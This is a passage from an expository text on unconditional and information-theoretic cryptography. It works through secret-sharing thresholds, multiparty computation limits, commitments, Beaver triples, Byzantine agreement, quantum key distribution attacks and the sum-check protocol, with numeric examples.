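The dealer may also cheat by handing out shares that do not all lie on one line, so that the "secret" depends on whose shares the parties use. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols* (1988), catch this with a coin toss. The dealer shares a second, random secret in the same way. Another party tosses a coin and tells the dealer to reveal either all the shares of the second secret or all the sums of the two sets of shares. If the original shares do not lie on a line, the second set and the sums cannot both do so, because subtracting the second set from the sums gives the original shares. A cheating dealer fails each round with probability at least one half and survives 40 fair tosses with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. The random second secret masks the original one, so the revealed numbers give no information about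 it.

Ben-Or and his co-authors avoid even this small error. Their dealer picks a random polynomial in two variables, which defines a grid of numbers, and gives each party one row and one column. Every pair of parties then compares the numbers where their rows and columns cross. If too many parties complain, the group rejects the dealer.

The protocols in both 1988 papers tolerate fewer than n/3 malicious parties. *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (Rabin and Ben-Or, 1989) raised the limit to n/2 with a check that stops Ben from altering his share. The dealer gives Ben his share s and a random number y, and gives Clara a random nonzero number b and c = s + b·y, all modulo a large prime p. When Ben later sends Clara his share, he must also send y, and she checks that s + b·y = c modulo p.

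The number y works like the tag on the client's order to the broker. Ben does not know b, so he can pass off a false share only by guessing the y that goes with it, and his chance is one in p − 1. Clara learns nothing about s in advance, since every value of s fits some y. She can now reject each false share individually instead of looking for the line that most shares fit. When t < n/2, the honest parties hold at least t + 1 genuine shares, which is enough to recover the secret.

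A cheating dealer could give Ben and Clara numbers that do not match, so that an honest Ben looks like a liar. To prevent this, the dealer supplies 40 such checks, and Ben picks 20 at random for Clara to reveal. The chance that those 20 all match while the other 20 are all bad is less than one in 137 billion.

### The thresholds

Rabin and Ben-Or also need a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message from a sender, even a corrupted one. Without it, the honest parties would have to solve Byzantine agreement, which means settling on one message when some parties tell different people different things. No protocol can do this without trusted setup once a third of the parties are corrupted. Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol still has some chance of error, because Ben-Or and his co-authors proved that no errorless protocol can tolerate n/3 malicious parties for every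 function, even with broadcast.

All these papers compare their results with the earlier one by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in *Completeness Theorem for Protocols with Honest Majority* (1987), which relies on a hardness assumption.

| Result | Corrupted parties | Limit | Most out of 10 | What it needs | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Or and colleagues; Chaum and colleagues (1988) | Semi-honest | t < n/2 | 4 | Private channels | None |
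| Ben-Or and colleagues (1988) | Malicious | t < n/3 | 3 | Private channels | None |
| Chaum and colleagues (1988) | Malicious | t < n/3 | 3 | Private channels | Tiny |
| Rabin and Ben-Or (1989) | Malicious | t < n/2 | 4 | Private channels and broadcast | Tiny |
| Goldreich and colleagues (1987) | Semi-honest | t < n | 9 | Hardness assumption | Negligible for a limited attacker |
| Goldreich and colleagues (1987) | Malicious | t < n/2 | 4 | Hardness assumption | Negligible for a limited attacker |

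All of these protocols also assume that messages arrive by a known deadline. Otherwise an honest party cannot tell a slow message from one that a corrupted party never sent.

For semi-honest parties, giving up the hardness assumption lowers the number of corrupt parties a protocol can tolerate from nine in ten to four in ten. For malicious parties, the limit stays the same, and Rabin and Ben-Or call their theorem "strictly stronger" than the earlier one. That is fair only if the private channels already exist. If the parties set them up with ordinary public-key encryption, they need the hardness assumption again. Chaum and colleagues note that their protocol would then still give the right answer, but the inputs would be only as secret as the encryption.

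The limit of n/2 for malicious parties holds even with a hardness assumption, because the honest parties must be able to finish alone. If t corrupted parties cannot read a shared result but the other n − t can, then n − t must be at least t + 1. Cramer and colleagues explain that in protocols for a corrupted majority, a single corrupted party can learn the result and then stop the honest parties from getting it. Goldwasser and Levin describe a more careful method that uses oblivious transfer (a way for one party to fetch an item from another without revealing which item it took), but a faulty majority can still stop some computations from finishing.

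Work in this area has contained mistakes even though it does not rely on hardness assumptions. Cramer (1998), in *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority*, reported that one of Rabin and Ben-Or's subprotocols, which researchers had believed secure, is insecure against an adversary that chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running. Replacement protocols in the same paper restored the result, but a system built on the original 1989 protocol would have been vulnerable to such an adversary. The errorless theorem of 1988 had no complete published proof until Asharov and Lindell (2011) supplied one in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*.

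### Two parties cannot compute AND

Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding whether to go into business together. Each enters 1 for yes or 0 for no, and they want to learn the AND of their inputs, which is 1 only if both said yes. If Ana enters 0, the result is 0 whatever Ben entered, so she should not find out whether he said yes. If she enters 1, she can work out his answer from the result, and no protocol can prevent that.

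Both parties are semi-honest and have unlimited computing power. Let T be the complete list of messages they exchange. Since both are meant to learn the result, we can assume the last message contains it.

Each message depends only on the sender's bit, the sender's random numbers and the messages so far. Let α(T, a) be the probability that Ana, with bit a, picks random numbers that make her send exactly her messages in T as long as Ben sends his. Let β(T, b) be the same for Ben. They pick their random numbers independently, so the probability of T is a product with one factor for each of them:

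P(T | a, b) = α(T, a) × β(T, b).

The proof then takes four steps:

1. If Ben enters 0, he must learn nothing about Ana's bit, so T must be equally likely for the inputs (0,0) and (1,0). This means that α(T, 0) × β(T, 0) = α(T, 1) × β(T, 0).
2. If Ana enters 0, the same reasoning gives α(T, 0) × β(T, 0) = α(T, 0) × β(T, 1).
3. Take any T that can occur for (0,0). Neither α(T, 0) nor β(T, 0) is zero, so we can cancel them and get α(T, 0) = α(T, 1) and β(T, 0) = β(T, 1).
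4. Therefore P(T | 1, 1) = α(T, 1) × β(T, 1) = α(T, 0) × β(T, 0) = P(T | 0, 0).

The probabilities of the lists that can occur for (0,0) add up to 1. By step 4, the probabilities of these same lists also add up to 1 for (1,1), so no other list can occur there. Ana and Ben therefore produce the same messages with the same probabilities whether both say yes or both say no. But the last message has to be 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so no such protocol exists.

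Steps 1 and 2 need the probabilities to be exactly equal, which computational security does not require. The cancelling in step 3 therefore no longer works, and two limited parties can compute AND under a hardness assumption. Unlimited parties still cannot, even if a small error is allowed. Cramer and colleagues, whose proof differs slightly, say that the argument extends to protocols with a small constant chance of a leak or a wrong answer. The proof also needs Ana's and Ben's random numbers to be independent, so it does not cover parties who received matching random values from someone they trust.

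The theorem does not apply to some functions. Ana and Ben can safely compute whether their bits differ by telling each other their bits, because each could work out the other's bit from the result and their own. Under a rule from Cramer and colleagues, two parties with unlimited computing power can safely compute exactly 8 of the 16 functions that turn two bits into one, and AND and OR are not among them.

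### From two parties to n

Suppose ten parties had a protocol that could compute any function while keeping its secrets from any five semi-honest colluders. Ana and Ben could then each run five different parties on their own computers. Each enters a bit as the input of one of their parties, and the protocol computes the AND of the two bits. Messages between parties on the same computer stay there, and the rest pass between Ana and Ben.

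Ana sees exactly what five colluding parties would see, so by assumption she learns only her input and the result, and the same is true of Ben. They would therefore have a private protocol for AND, which the proof rules out.

This works whenever t is at least n/2, because we can then split the parties into two groups of at most t members each. With seven parties and t = 4, the groups have four and three members. So the limit t < n/2 in the first row of the table is the best possible for protocols that must handle every function.

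Sums are an exception to the honest-majority requirement. Ben-Or and his co-authors show that parties can compute a weighted sum of their inputs privately against any number of semi-honest colluders. If 98 people in a company of 100 colluded in the salary protocol, they would learn only the total of the other two salaries.

### Past the threshold

Ana's and Ben's shares of the secret 7 are 10 and 2. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives 18, which is 7 modulo 11. If a protocol for ten parties uses t = 4, any five of them can recover every input and intermediate result by pooling their shares and solving a few small equations, without special hardware or new mathematics.

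With a secret-sharing threshold of five, four colluders learn nothing about the secret even with unlimited computing power, but five can recover it. Hardness assumptions often fail more gradually. For example, the attack on HAWK-512 disqualified the scheme, but forging a signature remained far from feasible.

Honest parties might never detect collusion between semi-honest parties, because the colluders follow the protocol and their messages look the same as those of honest parties. The colluders can also pool their records years later. A protocol can instruct everyone to delete old shares, but nobody can check that the others have done so. Standard definitions therefore give the adversary a corrupted party's entire history.

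Malicious colluders who exceed the threshold can also change the result and blame someone else. In the earlier example, four parties hold the shares 10, 2, 5 and 8 of Ana's secret, with protection against one liar. If Ben and Dan collude, they can work out the whole line, including Clara's share. They pick the false line 9x, which passes through Clara's 5 at x = 3, and send her 7 and 3 as their shares. Three of the four points now lie on the false line, so Clara concludes that the secret is 0 and that Ana, who told the truth, is the liar.

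Raising t makes collusion harder, but the scheme then tolerates fewer absent or dishonest parties. If reading a secret took the shares of all ten parties, the secret would be lost as soon as one party lost its share. The ten parties also could not multiply secrets by the method above, since that would take 19 parties.

Even below the threshold, the definition protects secrets only from corrupted parties, so honest parties may learn each other's inputs. Rabin and Ben-Or give the example of three parties, one of whom stops sending messages. The other two may then tell each other their inputs and finish the computation. A group that also wants to keep its inputs from curious honest members can design for t + 1 colluders instead of t, which requires more parties.

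Using a single number t also treats every coalition of the same size as equally likely. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer removed this restriction by letting the designer list which groups might be corrupted together. According to Cramer and colleagues, they showed that errorless protocols against malicious parties exist exactly when no three of the listed groups together include all the parties.

Suppose two rival companies run 20 servers each. An attacker might corrupt up to 18 servers at one company, or up to three spread across both. Any three such groups contain at most 18 + 18 + 3 = 39 of the 40 servers, so a protocol exists, although an ordinary threshold protocol of this kind could withstand only 13 corrupted servers. The protocol's security depends on correctly identifying which groups an attacker might corrupt. If both companies install the same software, one flaw could let an attacker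 corrupt all 40 servers. Servers that all run copies of one AI model have the same weakness.

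## Trusted setup and physical assumptions

With only two parties, an honest majority means that both are honest, so neither needs protection from the other. If Ana and Ben distrust each other and want security against unlimited computing power, they need something else to rely on. This can be a person or device that gives them matching secrets beforehand, or a physical fact, such as noise on a line, that limits what either can learn.

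### Why two parties cannot make a commitment alone

A commitment lets Ana fix a value now and reveal it to Ben later, like putting it in a sealed envelope. It is hiding if Ben learns nothing about the value before Ana reveals it, and binding if she cannot reveal a different one. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction need both properties. So would a reviewer who wanted to choose which parts of a plan to inspect before the planner submits it, without the planner finding out.

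Two parties with unlimited computing power who only exchange messages cannot have a commitment scheme that is both hiding and binding. Suppose Ana commits to 0, and Ben searches every sequence of random numbers she could have used for one that would produce the same messages with a commitment to 1. If there is none, Ben learns that she committed to 0. If there is one, Ana can find it too and claim that she committed to 1.

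- If no sequence would have made her send the same messages while committing to 1, Ben knows that her value is 0. The commitment is not hiding.
- If some sequence would have, Ana can find it too. She says that she used those numbers and reveals 1. Ben has exactly the records he would have if she had honestly committed to 1, so he has to accept. The commitment is not binding.

Allowing small errors does not help, because the better a commitment hides the value, the more often Ana can find a suitable sequence. Quantum messages do not help either. In 1993 researchers published a quantum commitment scheme that they described as provably unbreakable by either party. The proof had a flaw, and Dominic Mayers later proved that no such scheme can exist, as did Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau separately.

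A commitment scheme can rest on a hardness assumption about only one of the two parties. *Unconditionally Secure Commitment and Oblivious Transfer Schemes Using Private Channels* (Rivest, 1999) lists schemes of both kinds. One by Moni Naor, built from any pseudorandom generator, binds Ana even if she has unlimited computing power, but hides her value only if Ben's computing power is limited. Others hide the value even from a Ben with unlimited computing power, but Ana could change it if she had enough. If only one party might have extraordinary computing power, the other can insist on a scheme that doesn't assume that party is limited.

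### Rivest's trusted initializer

Rivest asked what people would use for commitments if P turned out to equal NP. His answer adds a third party, Ted, who hands out some random numbers and then leaves, possibly before Ana has decided what to commit to. With arithmetic modulo 11, the scheme works like this:

1. Ted picks a random line, say y = 4x + 6, and tells only Ana. He picks a random point on the line, say (5, 4), and tells only Ben.
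2. Ana wants to commit to 2. She sends Ben the height of the line at x = 2, which is 14, or 3 modulo 11.
3. To reveal, Ana sends Ben the value 2 and the line. Ben checks that the line has height 3 at x = 2 and passes through (5, 4).

To reveal 9 instead, Ana needs a different line with height 3 at x = 9. Two different lines share at most one point, so Ben rejects the false line unless the shared point is his. The line 8x + 8 would deceive him, because it has height 3 at x = 9 and passes through (5, 4), but Ana does not know which of the 11 points he holds, so her chance of success is 1/11. With a prime near 2⁴⁰, it would be about one in a trillion.

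Ben can learn something about the value before the reveal, although Rivest writes that he learns nothing. Ana's height of 3 differs from the height of Ben's point, so he can rule out 5 as her value. If the heights were equal, he could guess 5 and be right about half the time. With a large prime, both leaks are negligible, but the hiding is statistical, not perfect.

Ted learns Ana's value only if he sees the message she sends to Ben. He could still break the scheme by telling Ana which point Ben holds, or by telling Ben the line. If Ana and Ben cannot agree on one initializer, Rivest suggests using several. Ana splits her value into shares with Shamir's method and commits to each share using a different initializer's numbers. Four initializers are enough if at most one secretly helps Ana and at most one secretly helps Ben. In general, the scheme needs 2A + B + 1 initializers to withstand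 A who help Ana and B who help Ben. The parties again rely on enough people being honest, but those people only have to be honest once, before anyone knows what is at stake.

Ted can also make oblivious transfer possible. Suppose Ana has two one-bit messages and Ben wants one of them. Ted gives Ana two random bits to use as pads. He gives Ben a copy of one, chosen by a coin toss, and tells him whether it is the first or the second. Ben then tells Ana whether the position of the message he wants matches the position of his pad. Ana adds the pads to the messages, in order if the positions match and swapped if they don't, and sends Ben both results. Ben can remove the pad only from the message he wanted. Ana does not know which pad he has, so she learns nothing from his answer about which message he wants.

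This lets Ana and Ben compute the private AND that they could not compute on their own. Ana offers 0 as her first message and her bit as her second. Ben takes the first if his bit is 0 and the second if it is 1, so he receives the AND of the two bits and can tell Ana the result. The impossibility proof does not cover parties who hold matching random numbers like Ted's.

### Multiplying with a prepared triple

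Beaver (1992), in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization*, showed how to prepare multiplications in advance in a similar way. The preparation produces a "triple", which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Ana and Ben each hold one share of every number, and the two shares add up to the number modulo 11, as in the salary protocol. They want to multiply x = 7 by y = 2 without revealing either:

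| | Value | Ana's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| y | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| a | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| c = a × b | 9 | 2 | 7 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x and announces the result. Ana announces 9 and Ben 5, so both learn that x − a = 3.
2. They do the same with y and b. Ana announces 8 and Ben 0, so y − b = 8.
3. Since x = a + 3 and y = b + 8, the product is x × y = c + 3b + 8a + 24. Each party works out its share of this, and Ana alone adds the 24. She gets 2 + 27 + 8 + 24 = 61, which is 6 modulo 11. Ben gets 7 + 21 + 24 = 52, which is 8.

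The shares 6 and 8 add up to 14, which is 7 × 2, or 3 modulo 11. Because a is random, the announced difference of 3 was equally likely for every value of x. If the parties reused the triple for another multiplication, the announcements would reveal the difference between the two values of x, just as a reused pad reveals the difference between two messages. Beaver calls a list of such triples a "one-time table".

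Beaver wanted to make the computation faster. If an ordinary secret multiplication takes 10 rounds of messages, a computation with 100 multiplications in sequence takes about 1,000 rounds. If the parties prepare all the triples at once, they need 10 rounds for the preparation and 100 for the announcements.

### Who deals the triples

In Beaver's protocol, the parties make the triples themselves, using methods that require an honest majority. *Sublinear GMW-Style Compiler for MPC with Preprocessing*, by Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues, describes the options without an honest majority. An outside party or a trusted device can deal the triples before the computation starts, or the parties can produce them with a cryptographic protocol. This last option needs a hardness assumption, because two parties cannot securely compute AND from scratch without one. If a party keeps its records and breaks that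 protocol years later, it can read the other party's inputs, even though the rest of the computation doesn't rely on a hard problem.

An outside dealer does not need to know the inputs, or even which function the parties want to compute. But a dealer who remembers that a was 4 and overhears the announced difference of 3 knows that x was 7. A dealer who sets c to 10 instead of 9 changes the answer from 3 to 4, and neither party can detect the change.

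The parties can cheat too. If Ben announces 6 instead of 5 in the first step, the difference becomes 4, and the parties compute 8 × 2 instead of 7 × 2. To catch this, the dealer can also share a secret random number and its product with each value in the triple. Anyone who alters an announcement must then guess a matching change to the product, with a chance of success of one in the size of the number system. This roughly doubles the material to deal for large numbers, but for computations on single bits a simple version multiplies it by 40 or more. Boyle and colleagues reduce the extra material so that it grows only logarithmically with the number of multiplications.

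### Byzantine agreement without setup

Setup helps keep secrets in commitments and triples. It also determines whether parties can agree on a message when some of them lie. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe generals who surround a city, communicate by messenger and must agree on one plan even though some of them are traitors. In the simplest version, Ana has one bit to send to everyone. All the honest parties must end up with the same bit, and if Ana is honest, it must be hers.

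Four parties, one of whom may lie, can agree on a bit without any setup if each recipient knows who sent each message. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) gives a method that takes two rounds. Ana sends her bit to Ben, Clara and Dan, who then tell each other what they heard and take the majority. If Ana lies by sending 0 to Ben and Clara and 1 to Dan, then Ben, Clara and Dan each count two 0s and one 1. If Ana is honest and Dan lies about what he heard, Ben and Clara each have two correct reports out of three. The paper extends the method to any number of parties, as long as fewer than a third are liars.

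Without trusted setup, three parties cannot guarantee agreement if one of them may lie. If Ben hears 0 from Ana, and Clara tells him that Ana told her 1, he cannot tell whether Ana or Clara is lying. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a short proof that no protocol avoids this problem. Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (2021), present the proof as a thought experiment with six computers.

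Suppose a protocol works for Ana, Ben and Clara even if any one of them is a traitor. Take two computers for each role, all running the protocol honestly, and connect them in a ring in the order Ana, Ben, Clara′, Ana′, Ben′, Clara, and back to Ana. Ana's input is 0 and Ana′'s is 1. Every computer has the two neighbours it expects, so it cannot distinguish the ring from an ordinary three-party run.

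1. Look at Ana and Ben. They would see the same messages in a real three-party run if Clara were a traitor who ran the other four computers herself. Ana is honest and has input 0, so Ben must output 0.
2. Look at Ana′ and Clara′. They would see the same messages if Ben were a traitor running the other four. Clara′ must output 1.
3. Look at Ben and Clara′. They would see the same messages if Ana were the traitor. Both are honest, so they must output the same bit.

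Ben cannot output 0 and also agree with Clara′, who outputs 1, so no such protocol exists. The argument extends to larger groups whenever t is at least n/3, because the n parties can then be split into three sets of at most t members each, with one person running each set. Roughgarden adds that the impossibility holds even if the parties make random choices.

The traitor in this proof only runs four copies of an honest program, so the proof still holds when attackers are limited to feasible computation. Signatures alone do not help. If the parties create their signing keys during the protocol, the copies create keys too, and Ben cannot tell which key is Ana's.

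### A list of keys

If everyone starts with the same list of public keys, Clara can no longer run a convincing copy of Ana, because she would have to sign the wrong bit with Ana's key. Pease and colleagues showed that unforgeable messages allow agreement with any number of liars, but their method has each party check every possible chain of relays. With ten parties and nine liars, that can mean 109,601 chains for each sender.

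*Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1983) made broadcast with signatures efficient. Ana, the sender, signs her bit and sends it to everyone. In round r, a party accepts a bit only if it arrives with valid signatures from r different people, including Ana. The first time a party accepts a bit, it adds its own signature and sends the bit to everyone. After t + 1 rounds, where t is the maximum number of corrupted parties, a party that has accepted exactly one bit outputs it, and a party that has accepted none or both outputs a default.

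A traitor might show Ben a bit in the last round, when he has no time to pass it on. But that bit needs t + 1 signatures, and at most t signers are traitors, so at least one honest party signed it earlier and has already sent it to everyone. All honest parties therefore accept the same bits. The protocol uses on the order of n²t words of communication, according to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing.

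An adversary can misuse a signature from one run of an authenticated Byzantine agreement protocol in another run. Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin proved in *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* that if the parties run even two such protocols at the same time, with no way to tell the runs apart, more than two-thirds of the parties must again be honest. Giving each run a unique number that everyone includes in what they sign solves the problem.

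The list also needs protection. Whoever compiles it could give Ben and Clara different keys for Ana, which would leave the parties no better off than if they had no list.

### Pseudo-signatures

Dolev and Strong's protocol relies on a hardness assumption as well as setup, because an unlimited attacker can forge ordinary signatures. In the 1990s Birgit Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner showed that setup alone is enough by replacing the signatures with "pseudo-signatures" made from one-time authentication tags like those the client and the broker used.

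During the setup, every recipient sends Ana a batch of secret tag keys through a channel that hides who sent which key. To sign a message, Ana computes a tag with every key on her list. Each recipient checks the tags made with their own keys. Only Ana and that recipient know those keys, so nobody else can forge the signature except by guessing.

Ana herself might want to make a signature that Ben accepts but Clara rejects after he passes it on. Suppose her list contains 100 of Ben's keys and 100 of Clara's in random order. Ben accepts if at least 90 of his tags are right, and Clara accepts if at least 60 of hers are. To succeed, Ana has to spoil at least 41 of Clara's tags and at most 10 of Ben's without knowing which keys are whose, and her chance of doing so is below one in a million.

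Each further recipient must apply a looser test, so a pseudo-signature can be transferred only a fixed number of times. Each pseudo-signature also uses up keys. The setup needs either a trusted dealer or a broadcast channel that is available while the parties prepare. Afterwards the parties can broadcast without that channel, so Rabin and Ben-Or's honest-majority protocol does not need a permanent broadcast channel.

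The number of traitors that broadcast can tolerate therefore depends on the setup and not on the attacker's computing power:

| | Attacker limited to feasible computation | Attacker with unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|
| No setup | Fewer than n/3 | Fewer than n/3 |
| Setup | Any number, with a list of public keys | Any number, with pseudo-signature keys and a tiny chance of error |

### Proof of work

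One way around the upper left entry is to limit the attacker's hardware more tightly. A traitor in the ring argument has to run four computers' worth of the protocol, which takes very little computation if the messages are easy to produce. But if each message must come with the answer to a puzzle that keeps one participant's computer busy for all the time allowed, a traitor with one computer cannot imitate four. In 2015 Marcin Andrychowicz and Stefan Dziembowski used this idea, known as proof of work, to create a list of keys without trusting anyone. Participants get places on the list by solving puzzles, so a traitor's hardware limits how many places they can get.

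Bitcoin's participants solve puzzles continuously, and the system is secure roughly as long as honest participants control more than half of the computing power. It also has a small piece of setup, a newspaper headline from 3 January 2009 in the first block of its ledger, which is evidence that its creator had not started solving puzzles long before that date.

This kind of limit can fail quickly, because people can rent computing power. In August 2020, attackers rented enough to rewrite thousands of blocks of a smaller currency, Ethereum Classic, and spend the same coins twice. A shortcut for solving the puzzles would have a similar effect, and an attacker with unlimited computing power would solve them all immediately.

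### Physical assumptions

Physical limits can also take the place of a trusted person, and some of them hold however much the attacker computes.

| Assumption | What it buys | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy channel: the attacker mishears some bits | Secret keys, commitments and oblivious transfer | The attacker has better equipment than assumed, or controls the noise |
| Limited storage: the attacker cannot record everything | A very long key from a short one | Storage gets cheaper |
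| Quantum key distribution: measuring a photon can disturb it | A long key from a short one, over an optical link | Real light sources and detectors behave differently from those in the proof |
| Tamper-proof hardware: nobody can read or alter a device's secrets | A dealer of triples or commitments that is not a person | Someone probes the device, or its maker keeps a copy of the secrets |

Noise on a communication line is useful for commitments because neither party knows exactly what the other sent or received, but a cheater might secretly reduce that noise. *On the (Im)possibility of Basing Oblivious Transfer and Bit Commitment on Weakened Security Assumptions* (Damgård, Kilian and Salvail, 1999) shows how much reduction a commitment can tolerate. For example, if a cheater can reduce the error rate to 10%, commitments are possible only if the honest error rate is below 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 =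 18%.

If Ana flips each bit with probability 10% before sending it over a perfect line, and Ben does the same after receiving it, 18% of the bits end up wrong. If either cheats by leaving out their own flips, only the other's 10% noise remains. So two parties with a perfect line can produce a line with 18% noise that a cheater can reduce to 10%. Since they cannot make a secure commitment with the perfect line, they cannot make one with this noisy line either.

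Maurer describes how two parties, Ana and Ben, could expand a shared key of about 5,000 bits into a gigabyte of new key if the attacker's storage is limited. A public source, such as a satellite, broadcasts more random bits than anyone can store. Ana and Ben use their short key to choose, say, 40 positions in the broadcast, and add up the bits there modulo 2. An attacker who stored a random half of the broadcast has all 40 bits with probability about 2⁻⁴⁰, and missing even one leaves the sum completely unknown. Ana and Ben repeat this with other positions for each bit of the new key. Stealing the short key afterwards does not help the attacker, because the broadcast is gone.

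In practice, it is hard to make the broadcast large enough. A satellite sending 100 gigabits a second for a day would transmit about 1.1 petabytes. At $20 a terabyte, an attacker could store half of that for around $11,000, so a real system would need a far faster source.

Tamper-proof hardware is the easiest of these to buy, but attackers have broken it repeatedly. Intel's SGX keeps data in a protected part of the processor and uses a secret key to prove to other computers that it is genuine. Researchers extracted such keys in 2018 with the Foreshadow attack. In 2025 another group did the same on newer Intel and AMD servers with TEE.fail, which attaches less than $1,000 of equipment to the memory. Anyone with such a key can pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one. A triple dealer running on this hardware would then be only as trustworthy as whoever has physical access to it.

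Distance is another physical resource. In Adrian Kent's *Unconditionally Secure Bit Commitment* (1999), each party uses agents in separate places who must answer faster than light could carry a message between them. Neither agent can know what the other was asked, so they cannot coordinate a lie. The agents must keep exchanging messages for as long as the commitment lasts. In 2016 a team in Geneva sustained a commitment for 24 hours. Proof systems with several isolated provers depend on the same kind of separation.

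### Quantum key distribution

In quantum key distribution, Ana sends Ben single photons over an optical fibre. She encodes each random bit using either horizontal and vertical polarisation or the two diagonals. Ben guesses which way to measure each photon. Afterwards they publicly announce their choices, but not the results, and keep only the bits for which their choices match, about half of them.

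An eavesdropper who measures a photon also has to guess the basis, and guesses wrong half the time. A wrong guess destroys the original polarisation and makes Ben's result random. So if she intercepts every photon, about a quarter of the bits that Ana and Ben keep will differ. They compare a sample, and give up if they find too many errors. Otherwise they correct the remaining errors and compress the string to remove whatever she might have learned. Maurer summarises the proof as showing that she either measures strongly and gets caught, or learns essentially nothing about the key.

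Ana and Ben must also authenticate their public discussion, or an attacker could sit between them and agree on a separate key with each. Wegman and Carter's tags do this, but Ana and Ben must already share a short key to use them. Many products use the new keys with AES, and Ivezic, in *Information-Theoretic Security*, points out that the messages are then only as safe as AES. A one-time pad would avoid this but use one bit of key for every bit of message.

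Ivezic also warns that the proof covers an idealised protocol, not the equipment. In 2010 Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues showed how much this matters with two commercial systems, one from ID Quantique and one from MagiQ Technologies. Both used detectors that react to a single photon. Steady bright light turns such a detector into an ordinary light meter, which registers only pulses above a certain strength.

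The eavesdropper blinds Ben's detectors in this way and measures Ana's photons herself. For each result, she sends Ben a bright pulse with the matching polarisation. If Ben has chosen the same measurement as she did, the whole pulse reaches one detector and makes it click. If he has chosen the other one, the pulse splits between two detectors, and each half is too weak to register. Ben therefore records a bit only when their measurements match, so he always gets her bit and the 25% errors disappear. She then listens to the public discussion and carries out the same steps as Ben to get the entire key. He misses half of her pulses, but this doesn't stand out because his detectors normally miss most photons.

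Lydersen and colleagues controlled the detectors but did not run a full attack on a working link. Another team, which included Makarov, ran one in 2011 on a 290-metre fibre link at the National University of Singapore and obtained the complete key without being noticed.

Manufacturers first tried to repair the detectors. ID Quantique varied their sensitivity at random, so that an eavesdropper's pulses would cause clicks at the wrong times. In 2016 researchers tested the repair and found that a modified attack still worked.

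In 2012, Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed a more thorough solution that removes the need to trust the detectors. Ana and Ben both send photons to a station between them, which measures the photons together and announces whether certain pairs matched. The announcement does not reveal the bits, so even an eavesdropper who ran the station would not learn the key. Ana and Ben still have to trust their own light sources. A team in China ran such a system over 404 kilometres of fibre in 2016.

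Device-independent methods also remove most of the need to trust the sources. Ana and Ben measure pairs of linked particles and check that the results are more strongly correlated than any answers fixed in advance could be. In 2022 a group at Oxford used this method to produce about 95,000 bits of key in eight hours, between two devices two metres apart. That is roughly three bits a second, enough to encrypt one very short text message a minute with a one-time pad. The method still assumes that nothing leaks from either laboratory and that the devices cannot predict which measurements Ana and Ben will choose.

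## Proofs that bind any prover and arguments that bind only limited ones

Hiding a secret from someone with unlimited computing power requires an honest majority, a trusted dealer or a physical limit on what that person can observe. But someone with a laptop can check certain claims made by a party with unlimited computing power, without anyone else's help and without assuming that any problem is hard. Cryptographers call the party making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier.

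The simplest example is a formal proof, where every line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule:

1. If the reactor is running, the pump is on (premise).
2. If the pump is on, the tank is filling (premise).
3. The reactor is running (premise).
4. The pump is on (from 1 and 3).
5. The tank is filling (from 2 and 4).

The only rule here is that anyone who has "if A, then B" and "A" may write down "B". The verifier checks the lines against this rule and doesn't need to know anything about reactors. If the premises are true, no prover, however clever, can get a false conclusion past this check. A proof system with this property is sound. Many useful systems allow a small chance, called the soundness error, that a false claim gets through.

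Formal proofs can be too long to check, since the verifier has to read every line. To prove that no choice of true-or-false values satisfies a logical formula with 100 variables, the prover could list all 2¹⁰⁰ choices and show that each one fails, but the verifier could never finish reading the list. No known proof system gives a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula.

### The sum-check protocol

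In December 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the sum-check protocol, in which a verifier asks the prover random questions to check a claimed sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of 0s and 1s.

Take g(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2, with all arithmetic modulo 101. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 2, 2, 3 and 6, and the prover claims that they add up to 13.

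1. The prover sends the line 5X + 4, which should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 4 and 9, add up to 13.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and sends it to the prover. The line's value at 10 is 54, so the prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 54.
3. The prover sends the line 30Y + 12, which should equal g(10, Y). The verifier checks that 12 + 42 = 54.
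4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The line's value there is 222, which is 20 modulo 101.
5. The verifier calculates g(10, 7) from the formula, also gets 20, and accepts.

The verifier evaluates g only once, in the last step, which *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) calls the most crucial part of the protocol. Adding the four values directly would have been easier, but for a polynomial with 100 variables, the verifier would have to add 2¹⁰⁰ values, while the protocol would need only 100 rounds.

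Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 14. It cannot send the true line, 5X + 4, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, so it has to send a false line, such as 6X + 4. Two different lines meet at most once, and these two meet at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the prover can get its false claim accepted, because both lines have the value 4 there and everything it still has to show is true.

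If the verifier picks 10 instead, the prover has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 64, although the true sum is 54. The prover needs another false line, say 40Y + 12, which meets the true one only at Y = 0. At Y = 7 this line has the value 292, or 90 modulo 101. The verifier calculates 20 and rejects the claim.

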